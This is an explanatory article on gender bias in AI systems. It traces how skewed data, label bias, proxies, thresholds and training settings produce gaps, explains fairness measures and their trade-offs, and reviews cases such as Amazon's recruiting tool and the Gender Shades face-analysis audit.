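# Gender bias from training data and model settings in AI systems, and what dataset audits can reveal

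## What gender bias in an AI system is and where it enters

Gender bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system treats, serves or portrays people according to their gender. Examples include a hiring program that passes over qualified women more often than equally qualified men, a medical program that misses a disease more often in women, and an image generator that draws nearly every engineer as a man. The definition also covers differences that favour women.

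Popular accounts usually attribute gender bias in AI to data. In February 2025, UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, defined it as unequal treatment that an AI system learns from biased data, though the agency also mentioned the blind spots of development teams that lack diversity. Researchers tend to identify a wider range of causes. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) argued that the term "biased data" covers too many different faults to help people fix them, and that choices made well after data collection can themselves cause harm.

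Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from four leading research venues and found that 155 never defined the term. They want researchers to distinguish bias, a slant of some kind, from harm. A program that offers flu shots to the elderly first has a slant by age, but few people would object to it. Likewise, a measured gap between women and men is a fact about a system, and whether that gap is unjust is a separate judgement that depends on what the system is for.

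### How a model learns

The systems in question are models: programs whose behaviour comes from examples and not from rules that a programmer wrote out. For résumé screening, each example pairs a description of a past applicant with a label, the answer attached to that example, such as "hired". The examples together make up the training data, or dataset. A very small model might compute a score this way:

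score = w₁ × years of experience + w₂ × interview grade + b

The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the model's weights. They start out arbitrary, so the first scores are worthless. The training program compares each score with its label, squares the errors and adds them up, then nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the total. It repeats this until more nudging hardly helps. A large language model has billions of weights in place of three, but the outline is the same. (Engineers' texts, Google's machine-learning course among them, call the constant b the "bias". That usage has nothing to do with gender.)

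This procedure rewards any pattern that reduces error. The *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, contrasts two patterns a dataset might contain, that smoking is associated with cancer and that girls like pink. Most people would want a model to learn the first and ignore the second, but a learning algorithm has no general way to tell them apart, because the distinction depends on social norms and moral judgement.

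To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system classifies a case as positive. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter, where a person decides how probable spam must be before the filter moves a message out of the inbox. Language models instead assign a probability to each possible next word, and a sampling rule picks one. Suppose a model assigns 70% to "he" and 30% to "she" after a sentence about an engineer. Always picking the most probable word produces "he" every time, while picking in proportion to the probabilities produces "she" about 30% of the time. Developers or users control how strongly the rule favors probable words with a number called the sampling temperature.

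People use "parameters" both for the weights and for choices such as the temperature, which causes confusion. Google's *Linear regression* says that training calculates the parameters, while developers control the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. "Settings" is a broader and plainer word for everything people choose about a model other than its data: the inputs, the target, the size, the training method, any later compression, the threshold, and the temperature. The weights result from the data and the settings together, so finding a bias in the weights doesn't show which of the two caused it.

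### One résumé-screening model, from collection to use

Suppose a software company uses the résumés it received over the past ten years to train a model that ranks applicants for programming jobs. If most came from men, the model has few women's résumés to learn from. Even a representative sample can have this problem. Suresh and Guttag note that a group that forms 5% of the population will form about 5% of such a sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for that group. The scarcity matters only to the extent that the two groups differ in ways relevant to the task. If the same features identified good programmers among women and men, the model would learn about both from the men's résumés.

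Staff then clean the data. They may drop résumés that are incomplete or show a long career break. If more women than men took breaks, the career-break rule removes more women, even though it doesn't mention gender. If the company wants to predict job performance, the dataset also excludes a larger group, everyone earlier managers turned away, because only people the company hired have performance records.

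The company must next choose a target, which is what the model will predict. It would like to predict who will do the job well, but its files don't record that. It has to use a stand-in, such as "hired or not" or a manager's rating after two years, and the ratings carry over whatever prejudice the managers had. Sales closed, a seemingly more objective target for a sales job, may also reflect bias, because customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others and the workplace may be hostile to some of them, as the textbook's *Introduction* observes. The choice of target is a setting, but its effects appear in the dataset's label column, so the two routes overlap here.

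The remedy for gender bias depends on where the bias enters, as an example from Suresh and Guttag shows. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her co-worker has a model that seldom rates women as suitable job candidates. He also collects many more records of women, but his model doesn't improve, because its labels are human ratings of quality and the new records come with the same kind of rating. In the paper's notation, a function *s* draws people from the population, *r* turns their real attributes into recorded inputs, and *t* turns their real merit into recorded labels. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *t*, which was the source of the problem in the second case. Paid annotators can also introduce bias through labels. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example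 of people who label images of engineers disproportionately as male, after which a model may misclassify pictures of women engineers.

The company must also decide which inputs the model may use. Leaving out the gender field may not be enough, because a résumé is full of proxies, pieces of data that reveal gender without stating it, such as the name of a women's college. Many proxies are weak. The textbook's chapter *Classification* mentions that visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such signal is nearly useless for guessing gender, but a browsing history full of them can be quite accurate. A model trained without the gender field can therefore compute essentially the same thing as one trained with it. The company can't simply delete the proxies either, since some are relevant to the job. For example, the age at which someone began to program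 correlates with gender, but it also determines how much experience they have.

Leaving gender out of a model's inputs can hurt women. Course notes from the University of Toronto give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Women reoffend less often than men with the same score, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

Developers' choices during training also matter. Ordinary training minimises average error, so when men supply most of the examples, errors on those examples carry most of the weight. A single model for everyone may also fit badly if the same fact means different things in different groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, which studies suggest varies in complex ways by ethnicity and gender. One model for all patients may suit no group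 well, even if the data contains equal numbers from each. Suresh and Guttag first listed six sources of harm. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises a later version of their list, which adds a seventh, "learning bias", meaning modelling choices that widen gaps in performance.

Testing can hide all of this. If women make up a tenth of the test cases, an overall error rate of 5% could mean 2% for men and 32% for women. The test set may also include few examples from the groups the model handles worst. According to Suresh and Guttag, darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard collections of face photographs, Adience and IJB-A. A face-analysis program could therefore fail on that group with little effect on its benchmark score.

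Finally, the company sets the threshold, often based on how many people it has time to interview. If women tend to score slightly lower than men, the same weights can produce a wide gap between the shares of men and women who pass at one threshold and a narrow gap at another. Recruiters may then follow the ranking or override it, and the people they hire become training examples for the next version.

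*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides the process differently, counting nine entry points. It files Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool under "historical bias", in which the data accurately records an unjust world. The exact number of entry points matters little, but locating the fault is useful because the right remedy depends on where it lies.

### Three kinds of harm

A biased model can do harm by withholding something, by working badly, or by spreading a distorted picture of women or men. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of how computing researchers describe harm, uses the terms allocative, quality-of-service and representational. (It also lists harms to personal relations and to society at large.)

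Unequal allocation means that a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or housing, from one group more than another. The résumé model would do this if it ranked men's applications above equally good ones from women.

Unequal accuracy means that the system works less well for one group. The usual examples are face analysis and diagnosis, and in diagnosis the problem can be hard to detect. Women are more likely than men to go undiagnosed or be misdiagnosed for conditions where self-reported pain is a symptom, so a recorded diagnosis is a less reliable sign of disease in women than in men. A model that predicts these diagnoses perfectly will repeat the doctors' errors and still get excellent test results.

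Skewed portrayal includes both stereotyping people and leaving them out. A language model may write about women doctors as though "doctor" meant a man. A classifier with two gender categories can't correctly label people who belong to neither. In machine translation, a well-studied case, a system translating Turkish's gender-neutral pronoun into English must pick "he" or "she". Researchers tested dozens of occupations and found that they could predict the choice almost perfectly from the share of women in the occupation and the habit of writing "he" when the gender is unknown.

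Portrayal is harder to judge than allocation because people disagree about the right standard. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, but it is debatable whether an image search for "CEO" should therefore return 5% women. Suresh and Guttag leave that decision to the people affected and others with a stake, and report that Google changed its results to show more women. Any study that calls a set of images skewed relies on a standard, such as parity, labour statistics or the training data, and the same images can meet one standard but not another.

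### Measuring the gap

The standard measures of gender bias in yes-or-no decisions are simple fractions. In an invented example, 200 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group is qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants the model picks | 80 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants the model picks | 20 | 5 |
| Selection rate | 100 of 200 = 50% | 35 of 100 = 35% |
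| True positive rate | 80 of 100 = 80% | 30 of 50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 100 = 20% | 5 of 50 = 10% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the model picks, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it picks. A difference between women and men in the true positive rate or the false positive rate is an error-rate gap.

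Women do worse here by the first two measures. Their selection rate is 70% of the men's (0.35 / 0.50), below the 80% that US hiring guidelines use as a warning sign, though a ratio below 80% does not by itself break the law. The model rejects four of every ten qualified women, against two of every ten qualified men. Women also have a lower false positive rate, which is no advantage in hiring because it means an unqualified woman is half as likely as an unqualified man to be accepted. A stricter threshold for women would produce this pattern, with both qualified and unqualified women accepted less often than comparable men. A model that was only worse at distinguishing qualified women from unqualified ones would tend to reject more of the qualified and accept more of the unqualified.

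Overall accuracy barely shows the problem, because the model is right about 160 of the 200 men (80%) and 75 of the 100 women (75%). But it rejects a qualified person in 20 of its 25 mistakes about women, compared with 20 of its 40 mistakes about men.

Each measure can miss some unfairness. Selection rates can be equal even when treatment is unfair. *Classification* gives the example of a company that selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, at the same rate, so that the second group later appears to perform worse. Error rates assume that the labels are correct. If the "qualified" labels in the table came from managers who underrated women, some of the 50 "unqualified" women were in fact qualified, and the real gap is wider than the figures show. The word "positive" can also mislead, because a positive is good news in hiring but bad news in a system that flags likely loan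 defaults, where a high false positive rate hurts the group that has it.

### Dataset audits and output audits

Auditors can look for bias in the data or in the model's outputs. A dataset audit is a systematic check of the data that can happen before anyone trains a model. For the résumé model, an auditor could count the women, compare how often women and men are labeled "hired", and test how well the remaining inputs predict gender. An output audit tests the finished model's outputs for women and men. The auditor might produce a table like the one above, or resubmit the same résumé under a different name.

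A dataset audit alone cannot cover the threshold or the training method, because neither is in the dataset. An output audit captures the combined effect of data and settings, but a 20-point gap in true positive rates looks the same whether prejudiced ratings or a badly placed threshold caused it. Either kind of audit may also leave the labels unchecked. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of a collection of celebrity photographs, warns that rebalancing the data or reducing error gaps may leave gendered ideas about appearance unexamined in the labels.

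### Why most studies record two genders, as others perceive them

All of these comparisons require knowing who is a woman and who is a man, and the data often do not record this. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers, of which 151 dealt with gender. Of those 151, 138 treated gender as binary, and 114 of the 138 acknowledged this as a limitation. The usual explanation was that the available labelled datasets contain just two categories.

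Photographs pose a further difficulty because they show how people look, not how they identify. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a very large collection of web images, therefore records perceived gender, which a person or classifier assigns from outward signs. It uses only two categories because visual cues for a perceived non-binary gender are subtle or absent and automatic methods handle them poorly. The paper acknowledges that this choice adds to the erasure of non-binary people.

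Researchers usually infer gender in résumés and author lists from first names. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship among computer scientists, notes that the software for this returns only two genders. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a test against the self-reports of nearly 20,000 social science authors, in which tools that guess gender or race from names had overall error rates from 4.6% to 86%. For non-binary people, the error rate of gender tools is almost always 100%. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) matched the stated gender of 94% of respondents in a survey of transit riders, but the figure fell to about 87% for Black and Asian names.

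Excluding uncertain names does not solve this, because many Chinese names lose their gender association in the Latin alphabet. A study that drops ambiguous names therefore drops many Chinese people, and its sample no longer resembles the original population. In the transit survey, a stricter confidence cutoff would have disproportionately excluded women and riders of colour, so the researchers kept the looser one.

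How much this weakens a finding depends on what the study is trying to measure. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that discrimination often depends on perceived gender. A recruiter who has only a résumé responds to the gender the name suggests, even if it is wrong. A woman called Alex may be taken for a man on her résumé but not at the interview. On this view, labels inferred from names can give a valid measure of discrimination against people whom others take to be women, but not of discrimination against people for being transgender or non-binary. Dong and Wang add that every such guess overrides a person's own account of their gender, so researchers should use it only when they have no reasonable alternative. Most figures in this field seem best read as comparisons of perceived groups. A gap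 of zero between "women" and "men" is evidence about those two groups, but not about anyone the labels leave out.

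## Why skewed data and ordinary settings produce skewed results

Ordinary training can produce gaps between women and men even when nobody makes a mistake or wants a gap. Small invented examples are enough to show how, if the reader keeps track of what each one assumes.

### Too few women in the data

Suppose a model has to give everyone the same prediction, a single number c, and training picks the c with the smallest average squared error. Men supply 80% of the data and their true values average 10. Women supply 20% and average 14. Variation within each group doesn't affect the answer, so training in effect minimises

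0.8 × (10 − c)² + 0.2 × (14 − c)²

The lowest point is the overall average, 10.8, which is 0.8 away from the men's average and 3.2 away from the women's. Each group's error is the distance between the men's and women's averages (4) times the other group's share of the data.

With equal numbers of women and men, the best c is 12, and the error is 2 for both groups. Balancing the data spreads the error evenly but doesn't remove it. If the people who use the model are still 80% men, the average squared error among them rises from 2.56 to 4. The choice of error measure, which is a setting, also affects the result. If every man's value were exactly 10 and every woman's exactly 14, training on data that is 80% men with absolute error instead of squared error would give a c of 10, with no error for men and an error of 4 for women.

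The error goes away only if the model can treat the groups' patterns separately. If it has a second weight, so that it predicts a for men and a + b for women, training finds a = 10 and b = 4 whatever the mix. The number of women then affects only how precisely the data determines b. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives this for a linear model in which two groups share every weight except a constant. A group with n examples has an expected squared error of about σ² × (1 + 1/n), where σ² is the unavoidable noise, plus a small term that depends on the whole dataset. The 1/n term adds 10% to the noise when the data includes ten women and 0.1% when it includes a thousand.

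*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits any such gap in error into three parts. The first comes from a model too rigid to fit both groups, as with the single number c. A million more records in the same 80/20 mix would still give 10.8, so the remedy is a more flexible model. The second comes from having too few examples, and more data shrinks it. The third comes from recorded inputs that predict the outcome less well for one group. Developers can reduce this part only by measuring something new. Until they do, they can equalise the errors only by making some people's predictions worse than they need to be.

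Training settings can keep a model from fitting both groups well, even when it is flexible enough to do so. Many training methods add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, so that the model doesn't fit accidents in the data. With a penalty of 0.16 × b² in the example, training gives a = 10.4 and b = 2, with errors of 0.4 for men and 1.6 for women. The penalty causes the errors, but their four-to-one ratio comes from the data. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analysed models with this kind of penalty and found that there may be a best penalty, or a best training time, for avoiding amplified bias. They also found gaps between groups that adding parameters doesn't close. Stopping training too early is a related danger. According to Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, standard training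 can leave a model very close to one that has learned only the majority's traits, and they derived a minimum for the extra training needed to move beyond that point.

Imprecise inputs can cause a similar gap even when one rule is correct for everybody. Suppose the correct rule uses a person's skill, but the model has only a noisy test score. The noise flattens the fitted line, which pulls predictions towards the overall average of 10.8. If it halves the slope, the model predicts 12.4 instead of 14 for the average woman and 10.4 instead of 10 for the average man. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows more generally that the line sits closer to the majority, and that errors are larger for a group whose average is far from the population's.

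How many women should a dataset contain, then? Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as

error ≈ σ² / nᵍᵖ + τ² / Nᵠ + δ

where nᵍ is the group's own number of examples, N is the total, p and q set how fast more data helps, and δ is the error that no amount of data removes. (σ² is here a constant that the researchers fit to each group.) If gender is irrelevant to the task and the model handles this correctly, σ is zero and the mix makes no difference. If σ is the same for both groups and p is 1, the mix with the lowest error for the whole population gives a 20% minority a third of the training data. So extra women can improve average accuracy where the problem is too few examples, though they reduce it for the rigid model with its single number.

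### Labels that record past discrimination

Now suppose the data contains plenty of women but the labels are unfair. A company had 200 male and 200 female applicants, and 100 of each were qualified. Its managers hired all the qualified men, 60 of the qualified women and nobody else. A model trained on these decisions learns to predict "hired" with 100% test accuracy. Measured against the labels, its true positive rate is 100% for both groups. Measured against actual qualification, that rate is 100% for men and 60% for women.

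A second model recommends all 200 qualified people. The test counts the 40 extra women as mistakes, so this model scores 90%, and a developer who goes by test results will pick the discriminatory model. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues on these grounds that much of the supposed conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy against labels that reflect past unfairness.

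Perfect prediction is a strong assumption because it requires the data to contain everything that determined the managers' choices. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) makes a weaker assumption, that a biased process flips the labels of qualified people in one group to negative at random, with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 40% for women, and a person with a particular résumé has an 80% chance of being qualified. If the data reveals gender, the model will learn a score of 80% for a man with that résumé and 48% for a woman (0.8 × 0.6). With a threshold of 50%, it accepts the man and rejects the woman, who would need about an 83% chance of being qualified to be accepted.

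Prejudiced managers don't always produce a model with the same prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed that the model can instead favor the group the managers discriminated against, depending on what it predicts and for whom. In a hypothetical group of applicants with identical résumés, half interview well, and 80% of those would succeed in the job. Of the half who interview badly, 40% would succeed. The true success rate is 60% for both women and men. The managers hire all the men but only the women who interview well, and the files don't record how anyone interviewed.

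| What the model predicts | Score it learns for men | Score it learns for women |
|---|---|---|
| Hired or not, among all applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Success, among people hired | 60% | 80% |
| Success, with rejected applicants counted as failures | 60% | 40% |

The model in the middle row favours women because the women who got in had to meet a higher standard. Rambachan and Roth, whose own examples concern race, proved that the more biased the managers are, the more such a model favours the group they dislike. Their proof requires that managers have useful information the dataset lacks and that the record of success is unbiased. If supervisors also underrate the women they manage, the second condition fails. Conversely, managers who gave women an easier path would tend to produce a model that is harder on women.

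### Why deleting the gender column fails

Deleting gender from hiring data can leave the bias in place, because other columns may be correlated with gender. Suppose managers hired 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women. One remaining column records a hobby unrelated to the job, listed by 90 of the women and 10 of the men. If the managers considered gender but not the hobby, they hired 33 of the 100 people who list it (27 women and 6 men) and 57 of the 100 who don't (3 women and 54 men).

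A model trained on the hobby alone therefore learns scores of 33% and 57%. The average score is 35.4% for women and 54.6% for men, so 19 of the original 30 points remain after the deletion. With a threshold of 50%, the model accepts 90% of the men and 10% of the women, a much wider gap than the managers'.

A weak proxy distorts the scores less, but applying a threshold can still produce a large gap in acceptance rates. If 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men list the hobby, people who list it score 42% and the others score 48%. The average scores for women and men differ by 1.2 percentage points, but a threshold of 45% would accept 60% of men and 40% of women.

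Researchers have understood the problem since at least 2011, when *Fairness Through Awareness* called such leftover information "redundant encoding" and noted that it can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody is aware of it.

Training a second model to guess gender from the other inputs shows how much information about gender remains in them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this for several datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen member of one gender above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for Adult, a widely used set of US census records on income, and 0.998 for a collection of chest X-rays, which have no gender column to delete.

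Deleting the proxies too would leave developers little to work with. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) observes that nearly every input they commonly use correlates with some protected trait. The paper also shows how much a score that ignores gender can overstate women's risk. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men to avoid this.

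Deleting the gender column also fits badly with efforts to collect more women's records. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that representative data matters most when gender carries information that the other inputs lack, which is also a reason to keep the column.

### How a model can exceed the skew in its data

Suppose 67% of the kitchen pictures in a dataset show women, and a model must state the gender of a person in a new kitchen picture using only the kitchen as a cue. The model learns the correct probability, 67%. As with "he" and "she" for an engineer, its output then depends on the rule for choosing an answer. It outputs "woman" 100% of the time if it always picks the more likely answer, but 67% of the time if it draws at random according to the probabilities.

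The first rule is right 67% of the time and random drawing about 56% (0.67² + 0.33²), so developers have an ordinary reason to prefer the first. Random drawing also reproduces the skew in the data. Changing the sampling temperature can give results between those of the two rules, or less skewed than random drawing. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5 the model would output "woman" about 80% of the time, and at 2 about 59%.

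Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the first widely used measure of this effect. For each activity, such as cooking, they computed a bias score:

bias(cooking, woman) = pictures of women cooking / pictures of women or men cooking

For each activity, amplification is measured for the gender that appears in more than half of the training pictures. It is that gender's share in the model's predictions on new pictures minus its share in the training labels, and the overall figure is the average across activities. Men were the cooks in 33% of cooking pictures in the training data and 16% in the predictions. The women's share therefore rose from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 0.17 for cooking.

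In the kitchen example, a figure of that size could arise if the cook's gender were obvious in half the pictures and invisible in the other half, because always choosing the likelier answer would then produce 83.5% women. But cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects in a second dataset, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Without changing the trained weights, Zhao and colleagues constrained the final choice of answers so that gender ratios stayed near those in the training data. This cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

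In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found faults in the measure. Men make up 71% of the people in the object dataset but appear in only 56% of its pictures with ovens, so ovens are more typical of women. The measure still counts ovens as a male object because men appear in most of those pictures. As a result, it recorded a reduction in bias when the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens. It can also give two equally large errors very different scores, 0.2 and 0.033 in one of their examples, because it tracks only the majority gender.

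Their third complaint is that the measure combines two errors. A model may detect keyboards too often in pictures of men, or it may guess too often that a person beside a keyboard is a man. The men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% to 83% in the predictions, which seems to fit either error. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two and found that the model detected keyboards less often than it should have in pictures of men, so the fault lay in how it guessed gender. Their replacement measure therefore reports two numbers, one for each type of error.

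They also found that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, although only 71.2% were men. When they moved the decision threshold so that these shares matched, amplification on the old measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, so the threshold accounted for nearly all of the measured effect. Zhao and colleagues' constraint had reduced amplification only to 0.021.

*Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) extended the earlier measures to combinations of attributes. *DPA* (2024) found in simulations that the 2021 measure is zero whenever the dataset is balanced, no matter how skewed the predictions are, and that the version for combinations always indicates amplification. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) addresses image captions, where an earlier score could change with the software used to encode the sentences. A reported amplification figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing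 which measure produced it. All of these measures use the training data as the standard, so a model that exactly reproduces a stereotype can get a perfect score.

### Measures that cannot all be equal

Some gaps are unavoidable whenever two groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that really has the property a model predicts. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

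FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate and FPR is the false positive rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the model misses. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are true cases.

Counting people shows why the identity holds. Suppose a tool flags likely reoffenders with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both women and men, and that half of the men and a fifth of the women would reoffend.

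| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All people flagged (so that 80% are true cases) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

Among people who wouldn't reoffend, men are four times as likely as women to be flagged, even though flagged men and flagged women are equally likely to reoffend and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each group. To raise the women's false positive rate to 0.20 without changing the misses, the tool would have to flag 160 women wrongly. Its PPV for women, the share of flagged women who reoffend, would then fall to 0.5.

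Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about race. The news organisation ProPublica had criticised COMPAS because its false positive rate was higher for black defendants than for white ones, and its developer answered that its PPV was equal for both groups. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, equal PPV made some gap in error rates unavoidable.

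Real tools may achieve neither kind of equality. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) examined 4,020 cases, and its percentages imply that roughly 9% of the women and 17% of the men reoffended within two years. Only 16% of the women whom the tool flagged reoffended, compared with 34% of the flagged men, which suggests that the tool was too harsh on women. But among people who didn't reoffend, women were less likely than men to be flagged.

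Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores before anyone applies a threshold. The first of its three conditions is calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of women with a score of 30% are true cases, and so are 30% of men with that score. The other two are equal average scores for women and men who are true cases, and for women and men who are not. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

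Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. Suppose men and women must also have the same average score among true cases, x, and the same average score among everyone else, y. If the base rate is 0.5 for men and 0.2 for women, then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Hiding gender from the model doesn't remove this constraint, and neither does having a human assign the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

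Corbett-Davies and Goel think that the theorems mostly reveal conflicts between poor definitions of fairness. If risk differs between groups, applying a single threshold to accurate risk estimates will produce unequal error rates. They consider that policy fair in many settings because it treats equally risky people alike. They don't think calibration is enough to ensure fairness either, since a lender can keep its scores calibrated while ignoring information that would help creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods. However, their preferred policy depends on accurate estimates, which require accurate labels. If managers underrated women, the recorded base rate for women reflects that bias. An error-rate gap is therefore weak evidence of a fault until someone has checked the base rates and the labels behind them.

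### The size of each effect

The theory gives the direction of an effect under stated assumptions, but not its size in a real system. The size depends on how far women and men differ in the task, how many labels are wrong, how well the other inputs reveal gender, and where the threshold is set. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, the constants varied widely. For women in the Adult income data, the constant was 0.43 for the total number of examples and 0.08 for women's own examples. In an image dataset divided into animals and vehicles, nearly all the benefit came from a group's own examples. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values, because quite different constants fit the same data.

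Ceccon and colleagues found equally uneven results when they deliberately damaged datasets. In Adult, removing 80% of the women from the training data raised the gap in true positive rates only from 0.08 to 0.09, while changing 20% of the women's positive labels to negative raised it to 0.21. They divided a different census dataset by ethnicity, which was much harder to infer from the other inputs than gender was in Adult. In that dataset, changing all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative raised the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09.

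## Reports and outside tests of systems in use

Journalists, outside researchers and regulators have done most of the public measurement of gender gaps in real systems, usually without access to both the training data and the model settings. Amazon's recruiting tool, commercial face analysis, job advertisements on Facebook and the Apple Card are often cited, but the quality of the evidence varies widely among these cases.

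### Amazon's recruiting tool

The most famous example of gender bias in AI is an Amazon recruiting program that no outsider has tested. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

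By 2015 the company had realised that the tool did not rate women and men alike for software and other technical jobs. An applicant's score fell if the résumé included the word "women's", for instance in the name of a chess club, or a degree from either of two women's colleges. According to one person who knew the project, the tool also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

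Engineers edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally. Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways, a common problem with proxies. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the gender bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results that looked almost random.

All of this comes from five people who spoke anonymously. Dastin gives no figure for the share of women among the résumés or for the size of the penalty, and does not explain how staff noticed the problem. The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on the rankings alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they looked at the recommendations. It declined to discuss the technical difficulties.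 Nobody has shown that any particular woman was denied a job because of the tool.

Male-dominated data must have played a part in the bias of Amazon's hiring tool, and most accounts blame it. But a shortage of women doesn't by itself make a model mark down the word "women's". That also requires something else, such as worse labels on the résumés that contain the word, or a target that rewards similarity to past résumés. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a search for résumés resembling those in the training data is virtually bound to reproduce the existing workforce. With that target, a term that few past engineers used counts against an applicant even if everyone who used it was excellent at the job.

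Dastin does not say what the models predicted, so it is impossible to choose between these explanations. Another possible factor is that the models gave little weight to skills most IT applicants share, such as knowing several programming languages, which may have given the wording of a résumé too much influence.

### Commercial face analysis

Face analysis is easier to test from outside because companies sell it to anyone. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman.

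"Gender Shades" first examined the photo collections that researchers used as benchmarks. An earlier estimate had put Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test for face recognition, at 77.5% male and 83.5% white. IJB-A was supposed to be geographically diverse, yet 59.4% of the people in it were lighter-skinned men. Adience had slightly more women than men, but 86.2% of its people had lighter skin, an imbalance that a count by gender alone would have missed.

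Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries have many women in parliament and together cover a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. They recorded each person's perceived gender from their name, title and appearance. Women made up 44.6% of the benchmark, and darker-skinned people 46.4%.

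| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper derives these figures from what it calls positive predictive value. Its group totals show that they are in fact the share of each group's faces that the program got wrong.)

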